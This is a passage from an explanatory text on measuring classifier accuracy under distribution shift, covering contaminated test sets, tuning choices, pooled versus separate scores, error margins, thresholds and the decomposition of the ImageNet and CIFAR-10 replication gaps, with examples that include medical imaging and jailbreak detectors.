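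This contamination penalises better classifiers. When a photo of a flying fox has oranges in the background, a strong network that confidently recognises the oranges is marked as giving a false alarm, while a weaker network that overlooks them is marked correct. Removing the contaminated images lowered the false-alarm rate by more than half in some cases. Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that only manual checking could produce a set that was both clean and difficult. They built one, NINCO, by inspecting every image, and it contains 5,879 images in 64 categories.

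### Tuning on a different new source

Developers also have to choose settings such as how long to train and how large a model to use. They normally do this by training several versions and keeping the one that scores best on a validation set. If the validation set comes from the known population, this can select a version that relies on a shortcut, as it would select Classifier A over Classifier B. If developers use the new-population test set instead, that data is no longer held back from development. They can avoid both problems by using another new source for validation. With five hospitals, the company could train on three, tune on the fourth and test on the fifth.

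*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) brought this problem to wide attention. Many researchers had published methods for improving accuracy on new populations without explaining how they chose the settings, so some may have chosen them using the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common testbed of seven image datasets, and compared three ways of choosing settings, each based on a different assumption about the new population.

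| How the settings were chosen | Assumption | Average accuracy on new sources, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Validation data from the training sources | The new source resembles the training sources | 67.0% |
| Leave-one-source-out rotation among the training sources | The new source differs from them about as much as they differ from one another | 63.8% |
| Validation data from the test source | None, but the developers have seen the test population | 68.9% |

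Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the last method only as a rough indication of how much selection could improve, not as a valid test, and they advised researchers to label such results and limit access to the test source. The rotation did worse than plain known-population validation, but most of the difference came from one artificial dataset, in which the link between colour and label changes from source to source. Without that dataset, the difference in the averages shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8, which makes the result weaker evidence against tuning on new sources.

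Later evidence is mixed. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) used large tables of data that shift naturally, mostly over time. To predict flight delays, for example, they trained on 2016 to 2022, tuned on 2023 and tested on 2024. On several tasks, neural networks tuned on known-population data scored better on the known population but worse on the new one as the training set grew beyond about a million examples. When they tuned on shifted data instead, accuracy on the new population generally held steady or kept improving.

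*Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that outline abnormalities in medical images. In five of six searches, the setting that was best on known-population validation was not the best on at least one new set, though some of the differences were too small to matter. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), however, found that known-population validation was usually a better guide than a shifted validation set in tests on new combinations of familiar attributes. Its shifted set contained only one held-out combination, which may have been too narrow to represent the others. A shifted validation set helps to the extent that its shift resembles the one in the test.

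Testing each finished model on several new sources also reduces the benefit of improper tuning, because it is harder to fit settings to several populations at once. Yu, Zhang and colleagues measured this in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, using photographs of objects in different surroundings. In one comparison, choosing settings on the test data raised accuracy by 1.26 points with one test source and by 0.72 points with three.

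### When pretraining has already covered the new set

Many developers now build a classifier by adapting a model that someone else has pretrained on a large collection of data, often from the web. A source missing from the developers' own training data may therefore be in the pretraining data.

Yu and colleagues found signs of this in the standard tests. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and retrained either all of it or only its last layer on the training sources. For a set of everyday objects in four visual styles, retraining only the last layer gave higher accuracy on new styles than retraining the whole network (67.9% against 65.5%), so the accuracy must have come largely from the pretraining. On sketches, which look little like ImageNet photos, retraining only the last layer gave 45.9%, against 77.1% for the whole network. They recommend starting from models pretrained without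 category labels, or training from scratch.

The problem is harder to avoid when training data comes from web-scale collections. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* searched Google Images with pictures from ImageNetV2, a test set that researchers later built to imitate ImageNet's original one, and found very similar and even identical images online. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) compared versions of CLIP trained only on natural photographs with versions trained on equally large random samples of a web collection, which included drawings and other renditions. The versions trained only on photographs did worse on other visual styles, so CLIP's earlier success on those styles had depended partly on having seen them in training.

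Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, made CLIP "forget" DomainNet, a set of images in six styles, to approximate a model that had never seen those styles. Its accuracy was 45.5% on sketches and 53.0% on clip art, compared with 57.2% and 67.0% for a version that had received the same further training without the forgetting step. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos was also lower, at 48.8% compared with 52.0%. The procedure had evidently done some general damage, so the approximation is imperfect.

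A high score on a test set that pretraining covered may still predict performance on similar data, but it cannot show how the classifier would handle a source that is also new to the pretrained model. To test that, developers need cases that were never online or that date from after the pretraining data was collected.

### When the new set shares the old shortcuts

A test set from a different source, with no leakage, can still fail to expose a shortcut if the shortcut works there too. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* with models that answer a question by picking out a phrase from a given text. All ten models were trained on SQuAD, a standard collection of such questions, so SQuAD was the known population.

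The researchers ranked the models in two ways. The first used five known shortcuts, such as choosing the first name in the text when the question begins with "Who", or choosing a phrase close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it could not, and measured how much lower each model's accuracy was on the second group. They ranked the models by the average drop over the five shortcuts. The second way was to rank the models by accuracy, once on SQuAD's validation questions and once on each of five outside datasets.

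They compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than chance. The researchers also trained a new model on each dataset, and the table shows how much each one relied on the same shortcuts.

| Dataset | Agreement between its ranking and the shortcut ranking | Average fall in accuracy without shortcuts, for a model trained on it |
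|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (known population) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

(The paper gives 0.87 for TriviaQA elsewhere.) A correlation of 0.70 means that two rankings agree on about 85% of pairs. At 0.09 they agree on about 55%, which is close to chance. Two of the five outside datasets were much worse than the ordinary known-population test at identifying the models that relied least on shortcuts. The model with the highest score on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions lost 4.65% of its accuracy on average when shortcuts failed, compared with 3.61% for the least reliant model. SQuAD's own result may be inflated because both rankings used the same SQuAD questions.

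Models trained on the outside datasets help to explain this. They all relied on some of the same shortcuts as the model trained on SQuAD, and those trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on them about five times as much. The outside datasets must therefore contain these shortcuts too. A model that picks the first name after "Who" will often be right on such a dataset, which will raise its score as it did on SQuAD.

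Shared shortcuts cannot be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA strongly encouraged them in training and was still the best dataset for exposing them. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that format also matters. SearchQA texts contain markers between sections and NaturalQuestions texts contain references, so accuracy on these datasets may depend mainly on how well a model handles those features.

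Developers who suspect a shortcut can check a new test set before relying on it by counting how often the shortcut gives the right answer. If a metal token on the scan is as strongly associated with pneumonia at Hospital B as at Hospital A, testing at Hospital B will not show whether the classifier uses the token. This check works only for shortcuts that somebody has already identified. For question answering, one of the best-studied tasks, Štefánik and colleagues found seven shortcuts described in earlier work, five of which significantly affected most of the models they tested.

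## Pooled scores, separate scores and their margins of error

With two test sets, developers have two scores for each classifier, and it is tempting to merge them by putting all the cases together and counting the correct answers. The result is a pooled score, which is a weighted average of the separate ones:

pooled = (1 − s) × known + s × new

Here s is the new population's share of the test cases. The developers set it, often without meaning to, when they decide how many cases to collect from each source.

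### How the mix decides the winner

Suppose Model A is 96% accurate on the known population and 60% on the new one, while Model B is 93% and 80% accurate. The test has 9,000 known cases and 1,000 new ones, so s, the share of new cases, is 10%. Model A's pooled score is 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 60 = 92.4%, and Model B's is 0.9 × 93 + 0.1 × 80 = 91.7%. Model A has the higher pooled score, although it misclassifies twice as many of the new cases.

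Nothing about the models has to change for the order to flip:

| New population's share of the test | Model A | Model B | Higher pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.0% | 93.0% | A |
| 10% | 92.4% | 91.7% | A |
| 13% | 91.3% | 91.3% | tie |
| 20% | 88.8% | 90.4% | B |
| 50% | 78.0% | 86.5% | B |

The two models' pooled scores tie when Model A's 3-point lead on known cases exactly offsets its 20-point deficit on new ones. If s is the share of new cases in the test, this happens when 3 × (1 − s) = 20 × s, so s = 3/23, or about 13%. Adding another 1,000 new cases to the test would have given the other model the higher pooled score.

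A pooled score is the right summary when s matches the mix of cases in actual use. If a company knows that 30% of its X-rays will come from new hospitals, it can expect 85.2% accuracy from Model A and 89.1% from Model B. But the share of new cases in a test usually depends on how many the developers could find and label.

Giving each population equal weight is also a choice of mix, with s at 50%. The choice sometimes makes little difference. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested detectors of malicious prompts by leaving out each of 17 datasets in turn. The main detector's average accuracy was 81.8% when larger datasets counted for more and 80.6% when all counted equally.

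### The margin of error on a gap

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), the same formula given earlier for the standard deviation of a test error. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. Model B's 80% on 1,000 new cases has a standard error of 1.26 points, so its interval is 80% plus or minus 2.5 points. The interval for its 93% on 9,000 known cases is plus or minus about half a point.

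The two test sets contain different cases, so their errors are independent and the squares of the standard errors add up:

standard error of the gap = √(SE_known² + SE_new²)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula for comparing two models that were tested separately, and it works equally well for one model on two separate test sets. For Model B it gives √(0.27² + 1.26²) = 1.29 points, so the gap is 13 points plus or minus 2.5. The smaller test set dominates the result:

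| New cases (with 9,000 known cases) | Model B's gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 points | about 5 to 21 |
| 1,000 | 13 points | about 10.5 to 15.5 |
| 10,000 | 13 points | about 12 to 14 |

With only 100 new cases, the developers could not tell a modest loss of accuracy from a severe one, and collecting more known cases would not help.

Two models compared on the same test set tend to get the same hard cases wrong, so Miller advises working with the difference between their scores on each case. The standard error of the average difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B), where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. If the pairing is ignored, Model A's pooled lead of 0.7 points has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin shrinks to about 0.5, so the lead is probably not due to chance. The lead still holds only for a test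 with 10% new cases.

The simple formula is unreliable for small test sets and for accuracies near 0% or 100%. If a classifier gets all 20 new cases right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which includes every true accuracy that a standard statistical test would not reject, runs from 84% to 100% in this case. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and is usually a little wider, here 83% to 100%. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) printed Clopper-Pearson intervals beside each image classifier's original and new scores. With 10,000 new images, the intervals extended at most about one percentage point either way.

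Medical test sets are often far smaller. *Image-Level Data Augmentation for Radiomics-Based Classification* (2026) describes models that classify lymph nodes on CT scans, trained on scans from one manufacturer's machines and tested on 13 patients scanned on another's. One model had an AUC of 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.00. That was the highest AUC among the combinations of methods tried on those 13 patients, and the lowest was 0.30. Picking the best of many noisy results tends to overstate how good the chosen model is.

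An interval for a small set can also be misleadingly narrow. *A multimodal deep learning model for predicting impending rupture* (2026) reports an AUC of 1.000, with an interval from 1.000 to 1.000, for the nine patients scanned on one brand of machine. Only two of the nine were positive, so the AUC was calculated from just 14 pairs of one positive and one negative patient.

All these formulas assume independent cases, so the true margin can be much wider when cases come in groups. When Miller accounted for the grouping in DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, about what a ninth as many independent questions would give. Another remedy is to draw repeated random samples from the test set, taking whole groups rather than single cases, and see how much the score varies. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing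 language models, does this.

### Thousands of patients, one hospital

Grouping matters most when we want to estimate accuracy at hospitals in general. If Model B's 1,000 new cases all come from Hospital B, the interval of plus or minus 2.5 points describes only the uncertainty about accuracy at Hospital B. The sample for estimating accuracy at a hospital we have never seen is just one hospital.

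Suppose Model B's true accuracy averages 80% across hospitals, with a standard deviation of 5 points from one hospital to another. Call that spread τ. If developers test n cases at each of k hospitals, the standard error of the estimated average is about √((τ² + p(1 − p)/n)/k). More cases per hospital reduce only the second term inside the brackets:

| Test design | Total cases | Standard error of the average |
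|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases from one hospital | 1,000 | 5.2 points |
| 100,000 cases from one hospital | 100,000 | 5.0 points |
| 100 cases from each of ten hospitals | 1,000 | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 cases from each of ten hospitals | 10,000 | 1.6 points |

Spreading the same 1,000 cases over ten hospitals helps far more than collecting a hundred times as many from one. With only one hospital, the developers also could not estimate τ, so they could not calculate the 5.2 in the first row. *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies* notes that, in medical data generally, differences between settings cannot be identified from one setting.

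Separate scores can differ widely in practice. De Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, used data from 14 studies of patients with a type of brain haemorrhage, and held out each study in turn to test a model that predicted recovery. The AUC ranged from 0.52, which is close to guessing, to 0.84. Small samples cannot explain that range, because large studies also differed. A study of 1,500 patients gave 0.84, with an interval from 0.82 to 0.86, and a study of 2,143 patients gave 0.68, with an interval from 0.65 to 0.71.

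When there are several new populations, researchers can treat each one's result as a draw from a wider distribution and estimate that distribution's average and spread. Statisticians call this a random-effects meta-analysis. It produces a confidence interval for the average across populations and a prediction interval for the result in the next population.

*External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) reports both intervals for QRISK2, which predicts the risk of cardiovascular disease. Across 364 general practices, the average AUC was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.826 to 0.833. The prediction interval for a new practice ran from 0.76 to 0.88. A pooled analysis of all the patients would have shown only how precisely the average was known. In the invented example of ten hospitals with 100 cases each,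 Model B's average accuracy would be known to within about 4 points, but its accuracy at an eleventh hospital could be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. Uncertainty about τ would widen both ranges.

Developers who test at only one new hospital can still report the result if they name the hospital and do not present the result as the accuracy at new hospitals in general.

### A threshold fixed before the test

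A classifier goes into use with its threshold already set, so a fair score on a new population uses the threshold that developers chose on known data. AUC can stay the same even when that threshold fails. In the earlier example of seven X-rays, the classifier catches two of the three pneumonia cases at a threshold of 0.5. If a new scanner halves every output, the images stay in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.83. But no output now exceeds 0.5, so the classifier misses all three cases.

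Sheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ORDER-DR*, observed a less extreme version of this with a classifier for diabetic eye disease. They chose the threshold on images from the known collection and applied it unchanged to 1,744 photographs from another collection.

| | Known population | New population |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.976 | 0.861 |
| Sensitivity at the fixed threshold | 94.6% | 41.5% |
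| Specificity at the fixed threshold | 92.5% | 98.5% |

At its actual threshold, the classifier missed, on average, 267 of the 457 patients' images that called for referral, although its AUC of 0.861 suggests a weaker but serviceable classifier. With a much lower threshold, chosen to catch at least 99% of cases in the known validation data, it caught only 68% in the new population.

A threshold set on one population can give different error rates on another. In *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system*, researchers set thresholds to reach 90% sensitivity in one set of scans, but sensitivity in other sets ranged from 74% to 97%. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a language model's safety rules. They set thresholds to give false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts from a curated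 collection. On prompts from real users, one detector's false-alarm rate was between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model it monitored. They set the threshold using only 200 prompts, so some of the difference could be due to chance, but they calculated that chance alone would explain rates only up to about 9%.

One mistake is to respond to such a failure by choosing a better threshold using the labels of the new test set. The resulting score describes a classifier that nobody could have built without those labels. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) reports scores with and without this adjustment for a classifier of fake and genuine news articles, tested on topics that were absent from training. The scores are F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are real. F1 also falls when positive cases become rarer, as they did here. At the original threshold,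 F1 was 0.99 on the known population and 0.81 on the new topics. The best possible threshold for the new topics would have given 0.89. Reporting only the 0.89 would have hidden nearly half of the fall.

If a new method gets a tuned threshold while the model it is compared with keeps the default of 0.5, part of any difference between them comes from the tuning. In one test described in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), a model led by 0.089 in F1, with an interval that excluded zero, but the lead disappeared when the other model's threshold was also tuned on the known data.

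Adjusting the threshold for a new site is still sensible if the developers adjust it on one group of cases and test on another. Sometimes they don't need labels. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, rescaled a breast cancer classifier's outputs on a new scanner to match their distribution on a familiar one. They measured sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. On one scanner this score rose from 0.295 to 0.651, and 250 unlabelled cases were enough for a stable correction. On two other new scanners, where the old threshold already worked about as well, the score hardly changed. A corrected score is valid for hospitals that will also make the correction, so it should be reported alongside the uncorrected score.

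### What AUC leaves out

Even without a shift in the outputs, a high AUC may be a poor guide to performance at the threshold in use. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that AUC equals accuracy averaged over many thresholds and class balances, most of which would never apply at a given hospital. Tehabsim and colleagues found an extreme case after they had reset their thresholds on real users' prompts. For one family of jailbreaks, a detector had an AUC of 0.94 but caught only 11% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. The attacks' outputs were bunched just below the threshold, so lowering it slightly was enough to catch all of them, at a false-alarm rate of 7.6%.

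Pooling causes a further problem for AUC. Unlike pooled accuracy, pooled AUC is not a weighted average of the separate scores, because it also compares positive cases from one source with negative cases from another. With 9,000 known cases, 1,000 new ones and the same share of positives in each, 81% of the positive-negative pairs lie within the known population, 18% cross between the two and only 1% lie within the new population. Even if the classifier ranked the pairs within the new population at random, they would barely lower the pooled AUC.

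The pairs that cross between sources can distort the result in either direction:

- Suppose a classifier gives positives 0.9 and negatives 0.6 in one source, and 0.5 and 0.2 in another. It separates the classes perfectly in both, so each AUC is 1. If the sources are equally large and balanced, the pooled AUC is only 0.75, because positives from the second source rank below negatives from the first.
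- Suppose instead that 90% of cases in one source are positive and 10% in another of the same size, and that the classifier gives every case 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second. It has learned only to recognise the source. Each separate AUC is 0.5, counting ties as half, but the pooled AUC is 0.90.

In the second case, the classifier uses a shortcut that raises its pooled score. This is a particular risk with collections such as Fomin's, where some datasets are entirely malicious and others entirely harmless.

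### Test sets with only one class

Of Fomin's 17 datasets, six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. An AUC cannot be computed on such a set because it compares the scores of positive cases with those of negative cases. The study of impending rupture had the same problem, since all three patients scanned on one brand of machine were positive and all five scanned on another were negative.

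On a test set of only positive cases, accuracy is the same as sensitivity, and on a set of only negative cases it is the same as specificity. Fomin's main detector was 98.9% accurate on a dataset of attacks hidden in the responses of software tools, so it missed about 1% of them. It was 99.6% accurate on a dataset of ordinary instructions, so it raised false alarms on 0.4% of harmless prompts. A program that flagged everything would have scored 100% on the first dataset and 0% on the second.

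Some real detectors behave much like that program. Fomin also tested a publicly available detector made by the company Deepset, which caught 99.8% of harmful requests and more than 99.9% of attacks hidden in documents, emails and similar material, but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. It would have looked nearly perfect if tested only on malicious datasets.

A test set with only one class can also create a false gap. Hospital A's classifier was 89% accurate overall, with 80% sensitivity. If its developers tested it on a new collection of only pneumonia cases and it performed exactly as well as before, its accuracy there would be 80%. The apparent 9-point gap would come entirely from comparing accuracy with sensitivity. The developers should instead compare the new figure with the known sensitivity, which is also 80%. They would also need healthy patients from the new population to measure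 false alarms there.

### The case for a single number

Two scores make it harder to rank a hundred models or choose one product to buy, and people can quote whichever score suits them. It can also be argued that a second score adds little for anyone who only wants to choose the best model. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. The model that had ranked first came third, and the one that had ranked 64th stayed 64th.

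That argument works for shifts that affect all the candidates in much the same way, and Recht and colleagues copied the original procedure for collecting images as closely as they could. Larger shifts can reverse the order. Verma compared a simple classifier based on word counts with DistilBERT, a pretrained language model. DistilBERT was better on the known population, with an F1 of 0.999 against 0.991. On new topics, after Verma adjusted the test to have the same share of fake articles as before, DistilBERT scored 0.69 and the word-count classifier scored 0.94. Sheng and colleagues also found that the model that graded eye disease best on the known collection was not the best on the new one. Even where the order holds, a hospital needs to know whether the best available classifier is accurate enough to use, and it can't learn that from a ranking.

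A buyer who needs one number can calculate it by putting both scores and their own mix of known and new cases into the formula. The separate scores can't be recovered from a pooled score. A pooled score of 92.4% with 10% new cases could come from Model A's 60% accuracy on the new population, but also from any other accuracy there from 24% to 100%.

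## Working out what caused a gap

Two separate scores show how much accuracy a classifier loses on a new population, but not why. For example, the accuracy of Hospital A's pneumonia classifier could fall by 10 points at Hospital B for any of several reasons. If pneumonia is merely rarer at Hospital B, the classifier may need no repair. If Hospital B's patients are much older, the developers need more training images of older people. If Hospital B's radiologists define pneumonia differently, more images labelled under Hospital A's definition won't help.

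### Two test sets rebuilt from scratch

A well-known attempt to explain a gap used two standard image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the latter with 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories. By 2019, researchers had been tuning classifiers against the same test images for almost a decade, and many suspected that this had inflated the scores. To investigate, Recht and colleagues built new test sets by repeating the original collection process.

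CIFAR-10's creators took their pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under search keywords. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 picture to its keyword and used the same mix of keywords in their new set of about 2,000 pictures, so the airplane category again contained many stealth bombers. One researcher chose the pictures, as the original student workers had done, and another removed unclear ones. They also removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 pictures, and ran no classifier on the new set until it was finished.

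For ImageNet, the researchers collected photos from Flickr that were uploaded in roughly the same years as the originals. Paid online workers looked at grids of 48 photos and picked those that showed a given category. At least ten workers judged each photo, and its selection frequency is the share of them who picked it. The researchers then chose ten photos for each of the 1,000 categories so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original test photos.

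Every classifier did worse on the new sets, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet:

| Test | Classifier | Original set | New set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, a method older than modern networks | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
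| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early deep network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

The rankings, as noted earlier, hardly changed.

### Splitting the drop into three parts

Let S be the original test set and S′ the new one, and let D and D′ be the distributions from which they came. If A is a classifier's accuracy on each of these, then

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation always holds. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which is how much tuning on the old test images has inflated the old score. The second is the distribution gap, the real difference in accuracy between the two sources. The third is the sampling error from testing on a limited number of new images. Researchers can measure only the total because they can't observe A(D) or A(D′) directly. Recht and colleagues therefore had to rely on indirect arguments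 about the parts.

Sampling error is the easiest cause to rule out. No developer had used the new images, so A(S′) could differ from A(D′) only by chance. With 10,000 images, even a 99.99% confidence interval extends at most about two percentage points either way.

The better and generally later classifiers lost less accuracy on the new tests. Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7. Adaptivity should have the opposite effect, because later classifiers came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, likewise found no sign of overfitting after rebuilding the test set of SQuAD, a question-answering collection, although accuracy fell substantially on texts from sources other than Wikipedia.

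This argument cannot rule out the possibility that tuning inflated every classifier's score by the same amount. Testing for that would require images from the original collection that someone had kept hidden for years, and Recht and colleagues knew of none. They recommend that the creators of future datasets set some images aside.

That leaves the distribution gap, for which they also had direct evidence. They built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr photos and changed only the rule for choosing among them:

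| Rule for choosing photos | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take photos with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the photos with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers removed mislabelled photos from all three sets, but average accuracy still varied by about 14 points. A developer could therefore create or remove a gap through a choice that a paper might describe in one sentence.

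Checks on CIFAR-10 ruled out some simpler explanations. About 8% of the old test images had near-duplicates in the training set, and classifiers got almost all of these right. Removing them lowers a 93% score to (0.93 − 0.08)/0.92, or 92.4%, whereas the actual drop on the new images was 8 or 9 points. Nine graduate students also labelled the images that classifiers found hardest. On average they scored 0.8 points higher on the new images than on the old ones, so the new set did not seem harder for people, though they labelled only 115 new images.

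### A hidden bias in the matching

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the ImageNet sets were not actually matched, because ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people would pick a photo.

Two piles of coins illustrate the bias. Every coin in one pile always lands heads, and every coin in the other is fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but about half of their next ten flips will be tails. Similarly, the original ImageNet photos had already passed a quality filter, while the Flickr pool contained many doubtful ones. If eight of ten workers picked an ImageNet photo and eight of ten picked a Flickr photo, the Flickr photo's score was more likely to be high by chance.

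In a simplified model of the process, a share n/(n + α + β) of the rebuilt set has selection frequencies distributed as in the original test set, and the rest has them distributed as in the unfiltered pool. Here n is the number of workers per photo, and α and β describe the shape of the pool. With the illustrative values α = β = 2, the share that follows the unfiltered pool would be 4/14, or 29%, with ten workers per photo and 9% with forty.

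Engstrom and colleagues then asked 40 workers about each photo. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old photos and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. The new measurements used better-paid workers with good records, which may explain why both figures rose. But the bias also appeared in the original data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per photo instead of ten, the gap widened from 12 points to 14.

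Finally, they estimated what accuracy would have been if the new photos had truly matched the old ones. Reweighting by the new measurements reduced the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7, and two ways of correcting for the remaining noise reduced it to 4.6 and 3.6. They prefer the last estimate, which has a margin of 1.5 points and implies that the mismatch accounts for about 8 of the original 11.7 points. The exact figure depends on the statistical model, but the mismatch accounts for at least half of the gap in all three estimates.

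The correction also weakens part of the case against adaptivity. After the correction, each extra point on the old test came with 1.01 extra points on the new one, give or take 0.09. It is therefore no longer clear that later classifiers lost less accuracy than earlier ones, though nothing suggests they lost more. The unexplained 3.6 points could include some uniform inflation, a real difference between the sources, or differences between workers that the analysis did not model. Two groups of workers, years apart, had also approved the old photos, while only one group had approved the new ones.

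The 72.2% figure is still correct as the share of new photos that the best network classified correctly. But the explanation has changed, and most of the drop now seems to come from the new set having a larger share of photos that people also find doubtful.

Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, found something similar in CIFAR-10. They trained a group of networks from different random starts and gave each image a confusion score, which is high when the networks' combined answer is spread over several categories. Average accuracy was 83% on the original test set, 71% on the rebuilt one and 69% on CIFAR-10.2, a second rebuild that used different annotators (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021). The average confusion score was 0.36 on the original, 0.55 on the first rebuild and 0.54 on CIFAR-10.2, and the most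 confusing images accounted for most of the lost accuracy. Because the score depends on the training data, an image can score high either because it is unclear or because the training data contained nothing like it.

### Reweighting by class frequency

Most developers have less evidence about what caused a gap, because their two populations differ in many ways at once and nobody tried to match them. They can start by comparing how common each category is in the two populations, which requires no further data.

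Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. If half the cases are positive, its accuracy is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 70 = 80%. If a tenth are positive, its accuracy is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 70 = 72%. The 8-point gap comes entirely from the difference in the share of positive cases, because sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

To remove this effect, developers measure sensitivity and specificity on the new population and weight them by the known population's class frequencies. If sensitivity has also fallen, to 85%, accuracy on the new population is 0.1 × 85 + 0.9 × 70 = 71.5%, 8.5 points below the known score. Reweighting to half positives, as in the known population, gives 77.5%. Of the 8.5 points, 6 come from the change in class frequency and 2.5 from the lower sensitivity. With more than two categories, developers reweight the accuracy in each category the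 same way.

The calculation is also worth doing when there is no gap. If 10% of the known cases and 50% of the new ones are positive, and specificity is 70% on both, accuracy would be 72% on both even if sensitivity fell from 90% on the known cases to 74% on the new ones.

In the rebuilt CIFAR-10 set, ships made up 8% of the images instead of 10%. When Recht and colleagues built a version with the same number of images in each class, the weaker classifiers gained about 0.3 points of accuracy and the best one gained nothing, so class frequency explained almost none of the drop.

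Reweighting needs enough cases of every class. If only 20 of 200 new cases are positive, a sensitivity of 90% has a standard error of 6.7 points, and if those 20 cases get half the weight, much of that uncertainty carries over into the reweighted accuracy. Reweighting also can't explain the gap that remains. A lower sensitivity could come from fainter signs of disease, a new scanner or stricter labels. A fall in sensitivity alongside a rise in specificity, as in the eye-disease classifier described earlier, suggests that the outputs have shifted relative to the threshold.

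### Training a reference model on the new population

The new cases may simply be harder. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, gives the example of a program that finds heads of wheat in photos of fields. It is trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart. If the North American fields are denser, even a program trained on them would score lower there than a program trained on European fields scores in Europe.

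The control is to train a second model of the same type on data from the new population and test both models on the same new cases. Suppose that Hospital A's classifier scores 89% at home and 75% at Hospital B, and that a reference model trained with Hospital B's images scores 85% there. The gap splits into two parts:

- 89 − 85 = 4 points, which the reference model loses too, so Hospital B's cases are probably harder.
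- 85 − 75 = 10 points, which training on Hospital B's data recovers.

The cleanest reference model would train only on the new population, with as many cases as the original model had. Koh and colleagues could not do this for any of their datasets, because too little data came from the new populations. Where they could, they replaced part of the original training data with new-population cases and kept the total about the same. These are three of their results:

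| Task | Score | Reference model, trained on both populations | Model trained on the known population | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding wheat heads | Average accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% | 13.7 points |
| Identifying genetic changes from cell images | Average accuracy | 39.8% | 29.9% | 9.9 points |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% | 16.3 points |

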